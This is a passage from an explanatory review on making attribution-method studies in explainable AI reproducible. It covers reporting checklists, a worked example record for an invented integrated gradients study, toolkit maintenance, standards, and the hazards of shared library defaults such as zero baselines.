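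The second team would also have to make some of the same judgements. In the main study, two people read the participants' written answers and excluded 48 of the 240 for copied text or serious misunderstandings. Their agreement on whom to include was 0.643 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so another pair might exclude different people. Sixt and colleagues limited this problem by registering their hypotheses and statistical tests before they collected any data.

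They also decided to share the dataset, model, code and tutorial videos. The videos taught participants how to read the explanations, so a team that made its own videos could get different results from the same pictures.

### What the existing checklists cover

Le and colleagues recommend that anyone who evaluates explanations with a toolkit report the name of the metric, the version of the toolkit and the settings. Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the attribution itself in more detail. It has ten items in three groups:

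- **The question:** the model and the output it explains; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the baseline.
- **The method:** how the software fills in missing features; the path or sampling scheme; which formal properties the method satisfies; the approximation error, number of samples and seeds.
- **The evidence:** a randomisation test; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; the known weaknesses that apply.

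None of the ten items covers the name or version of the attribution library, so the two sets of advice work best together. But a paper could follow both and still omit details that a second laboratory needs.

In their own example of an integrated gradients (IG) study, Sarpong and Commey specify a ResNet-50 classifier, the logit of the predicted class, a blurred baseline and 200 steps. They give a score of 0.74 on an insertion test, which adds pixels back in order of importance. They do not say which trained weights the network had, which images the researchers used or how many pixels they added at a time. Without these details, a second laboratory that got 0.70 could not tell whether it had failed to reproduce the result.

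Their other example, a SHAP study of a credit model, reports an infidelity of 0.012 and the size of the noise but doesn't name the program that computed the infidelity. When Le and colleagues scored the same heatmap with different programs, infidelity varied by a factor of about 20,000. According to the example, the explanations also changed under "random weights", but the model is an ensemble of decision trees, which have splits and leaf values rather than network weights. Readers therefore have to guess what the researchers would have randomised.

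Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a shorter checklist with a different purpose. One of its five questions is whether any experiment could refute the paper's main claim. That question is also useful for repeat attempts, because a second team needs to know what result would count against the claim.

### An example record

The record below is for an invented study that compares IG with random scores. The results are made up, and the version numbers only show the level of detail required.

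| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | IG has a higher mean faithfulness correlation than random scores on this network |
| Tolerance | A second run should give a mean for IG within 0.01 of the original |
| Images | 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with file names in a shared list |
| Image preparation | Shorter side resized to 232 pixels (bilinear, antialiased), central crop of 224 by 224; channel means of 0.485, 0.456, 0.406 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224, 0.225 |
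| Model | ResNet-50, torchvision weights IMAGENET1K_V2, hash of the weight file, evaluation mode |
| Software | Python 3.11.9, PyTorch 2.6.0, torchvision 0.21.0, Captum 0.8.0, Quantus 0.5.3 |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA A100, CUDA 12.4, 32-bit arithmetic |
| Output explained | Logit of the predicted class |
| Baseline | Black: −2.118, −2.036, −1.804 in the three channels after normalisation |
| Path and steps | Straight line, 200 points, Gauss–Legendre rule |
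| Factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) | Included |
| Completeness check | Median gap of 0.3% of the change in the logit, largest gap 2.4% |
| Post-processing | Channels summed, signs kept, no smoothing, clipping or scaling before scoring |
| Randomisation test | All layers randomised at once; mean rank correlation 0.02 with signs kept |
| Faithfulness metric | Faithfulness correlation; 500 random subsets of 1,000 pixels; black fill-in; Pearson correlation; no absolute values or normalisation |
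| Stability metric | Max-sensitivity; 10 noisy copies per image; radius 0.02; mean 0.18 |
| Seeds | 0–4 for the pixel subsets, 10–14 for the random weights, 20–24 for the noisy copies, 30–34 for the random scores; IG uses none |
| Result | IG 0.210 (0.208 to 0.211 across seeds), random scores 0.000 |
| Known weaknesses | Pixels close to black get scores near zero; black patches may disrupt the network |
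| Shared files | Exact version of the code, list of installed packages, unrounded attributions, scores for each image |

A study has to give the baseline in numbers because "zero baseline" is ambiguous. Image code usually subtracts a mean colour and divides by a standard deviation before passing the image to the network. An array of zeros then represents the mean colour, not black. A pixel with a red value of 0.485 becomes 0 after normalisation, so its red channel gets no attribution with a baseline of zeros. With a black baseline, the attribution is 2.118 times the average gradient.

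The network's name is also ambiguous. The torchvision library has two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, and the standard preparation resizes images to 256 pixels for one and 232 for the other. The record includes "evaluation mode" because batch normalisation works differently during training, using the mean and variance of the current batch. If a script left the network in training mode, the heatmap for one image would depend on the other images in the batch.

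The tolerance is based on the sampling error. With 500 random subsets, the standard error of the score for one image is about 1/√500, or 0.045. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces it to about 0.0014. Two runs with different seeds should therefore differ by less than 0.004 about 95% of the time, and the tolerance of 0.01 leaves some room for differences in hardware. If a second laboratory gets 0.180, sampling error is not a plausible explanation, and the laboratory should look for a difference in the code or settings.

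A record of this length fits in an appendix, and a script can write most of it. Another laboratory could follow every entry and get 0.210, but that would not show that the recorded choices were right. The ranking of IG against some other method might still change with a blurred fill-in.

### Whether the software will still run

A recorded version number helps only if people can still install that version. Anders and colleagues report that Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy each have automated tests and use continuous integration, which runs the tests whenever a developer changes the code. IG on the earlier linear function 2x₁ + 4x₂ would make a good test, because if a developer accidentally removed the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), wrong scores would reveal the mistake before it reached users.

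Tests catch only the mistakes someone thought to check for. Anders and colleagues describe Captum as fully tested, yet its DeepLIFT code applied a normalisation step to the wrong kind of output.

Tests also do not ensure that a package is maintained. DeepExplain has tests and continuous integration, but Anders and colleagues found that its developers had not maintained it for several years. They also list TorchRay as unmaintained. The LRP Toolbox, an early package for several programming environments, is no longer maintained either. One of its versions was written for Caffe, a deep learning framework that was discontinued in 2018.

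Results from abandoned packages may still be correct, but repeating them can require old versions of Python, the deep learning framework and the graphics drivers. Researchers can make this easier by publishing a container, a file that bundles a program with most of the software it needs, although the container may not work on new graphics processors.

Peter and colleagues provide some evidence on how much explanation software is ready to use. On 5 December 2025 they searched GitHub for packages that explain time series classifiers or evaluate the explanations:

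| Step | Repositories left |
|---|---|
| Five searches | 750 |
| Remove duplicates | 589 |
| Remove those with fewer than four stars and fewer than four forks | 115 |
| Check the rest by hand | 6 |

Stars are users' bookmarks, and forks are copies that users make to work on. In the last step, the team excluded repositories that did not claim to support time series, offered fewer than two explanation methods and fewer than two metrics, could not be installed as a Python package, or had no publication or adequate instructions.

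The popularity filter removed 474 of the 589 repositories before anyone checked whether they worked, so it would be wrong to conclude that 583 were unusable. Two of the five search phrases did not mention time series, so many of those 583 were probably made for images or tables. The search was also limited to GitHub.

Maintenance varied even among the six that remained. XTSC-Bench was last updated in October 2023 and tsCaptum in November 2024, both more than a year before the search. In the earlier review by Le and colleagues, 7 of 17 toolkits scored 2 or less out of 5 for maintenance.

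Both teams used the same maintenance score. A toolkit gets two points for several commits (saved changes to the code) on different days, two for a commit in the past six months and one for numbered releases. The score therefore measures how actively the code is maintained, not whether it is correct. TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2 both scored 5, although they are the two packages that gave conflicting IG maps.

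Academic projects often cannot pay for software maintenance once a grant ends. Peter and colleagues point to Galaxy, a publicly funded platform that biologists share for analysing data, and argue that explainable AI research would benefit from a similar community effort.

### Formal standards

No widely adopted standard specifies how a laboratory should test an attribution library. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification, describes approaches to explainability and gives guidance on when they apply. It can help an organisation choose a kind of explanation, but it is not a set of test cases with expected answers.

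Legal requirements are even more general. Peter and colleagues cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight so that people can interpret a system's outputs. A company could try to meet that requirement with heatmaps from either of two libraries, even if their heatmaps disagree. Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal, not a standard the community has ratified.

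Without a standard, toolkit developers could at least compare their metrics with those of other toolkits and with the original implementation, as Le and colleagues encourage. A small public collection of models, inputs and correct scores would make these comparisons routine, and the hand-built networks of XAI-Units are a start.

### Shared code and shared defaults

If most laboratories use the same library, a mistake in it affects all of them. Their results also agree, so there is no disagreement to alert them to the mistake. However, developers can test shared code more thoroughly and correct it in one place.

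Suppose 20 laboratories each write their own IG code, and each has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake. On average, two will be wrong, and there is an 88% chance that at least one is. But their mistakes will probably differ, so comparing results may reveal them. If all 20 instead use one well-tested library with a 1% chance of a serious mistake, the average number of laboratories with a serious mistake falls from 2 to 0.2, but there is a 1% chance that all 20 are wrong in the same way.

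The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever shared code is more reliable than code written by a single laboratory. This favours sharing code and occasionally checking it against an independent implementation, to catch the rare mistake that affects everyone. One such implementation may be enough if its developers did not copy from the library.

Correcting a mistake in shared software helps only people who install the new version, and it does not change published results. Suppose a library's developers discover that version 2.1 gave wrong scores and fix the error in version 2.2. Readers can then find the papers that name version 2.1 and recompute their results, but they cannot tell whether a paper that says only "we used IG" is affected.

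A default can be harmful even when the code is correct. Sarpong and Commey say that a zero baseline is "almost always wrong for image inputs" and recommend a blurred or average image. If the user does not supply a baseline, Captum uses zeros, which represent the mean colour in normalised images but black in unnormalised ones. The mean colour is closer to what Sarpong and Commey recommend, so the same default can be reasonable in one laboratory and poor in another, perhaps without either having chosen it deliberately.

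The right baseline depends on what the researcher wants to compare the image with, so testing cannot determine it. If thousands of papers use the same default, it may come to look like an established standard even though no one has argued for it. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, more people chose methods for convenience or popularity than for the research behind them, which suggests that this risk is realistic.

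Shared software should probably handle the arithmetic and leave the modelling choices to the user. The integration rule and the completeness check have correct answers, so developers can test them. A library could stop with an error unless the user chooses the baseline, the fill-in value and the output to explain. Captum similarly requires users to supply the perturbation for infidelity. Requiring these choices would make the library less convenient, and some users may copy a value from the first example they find. But the value would still appear in their own code, where a reader could find and question it.
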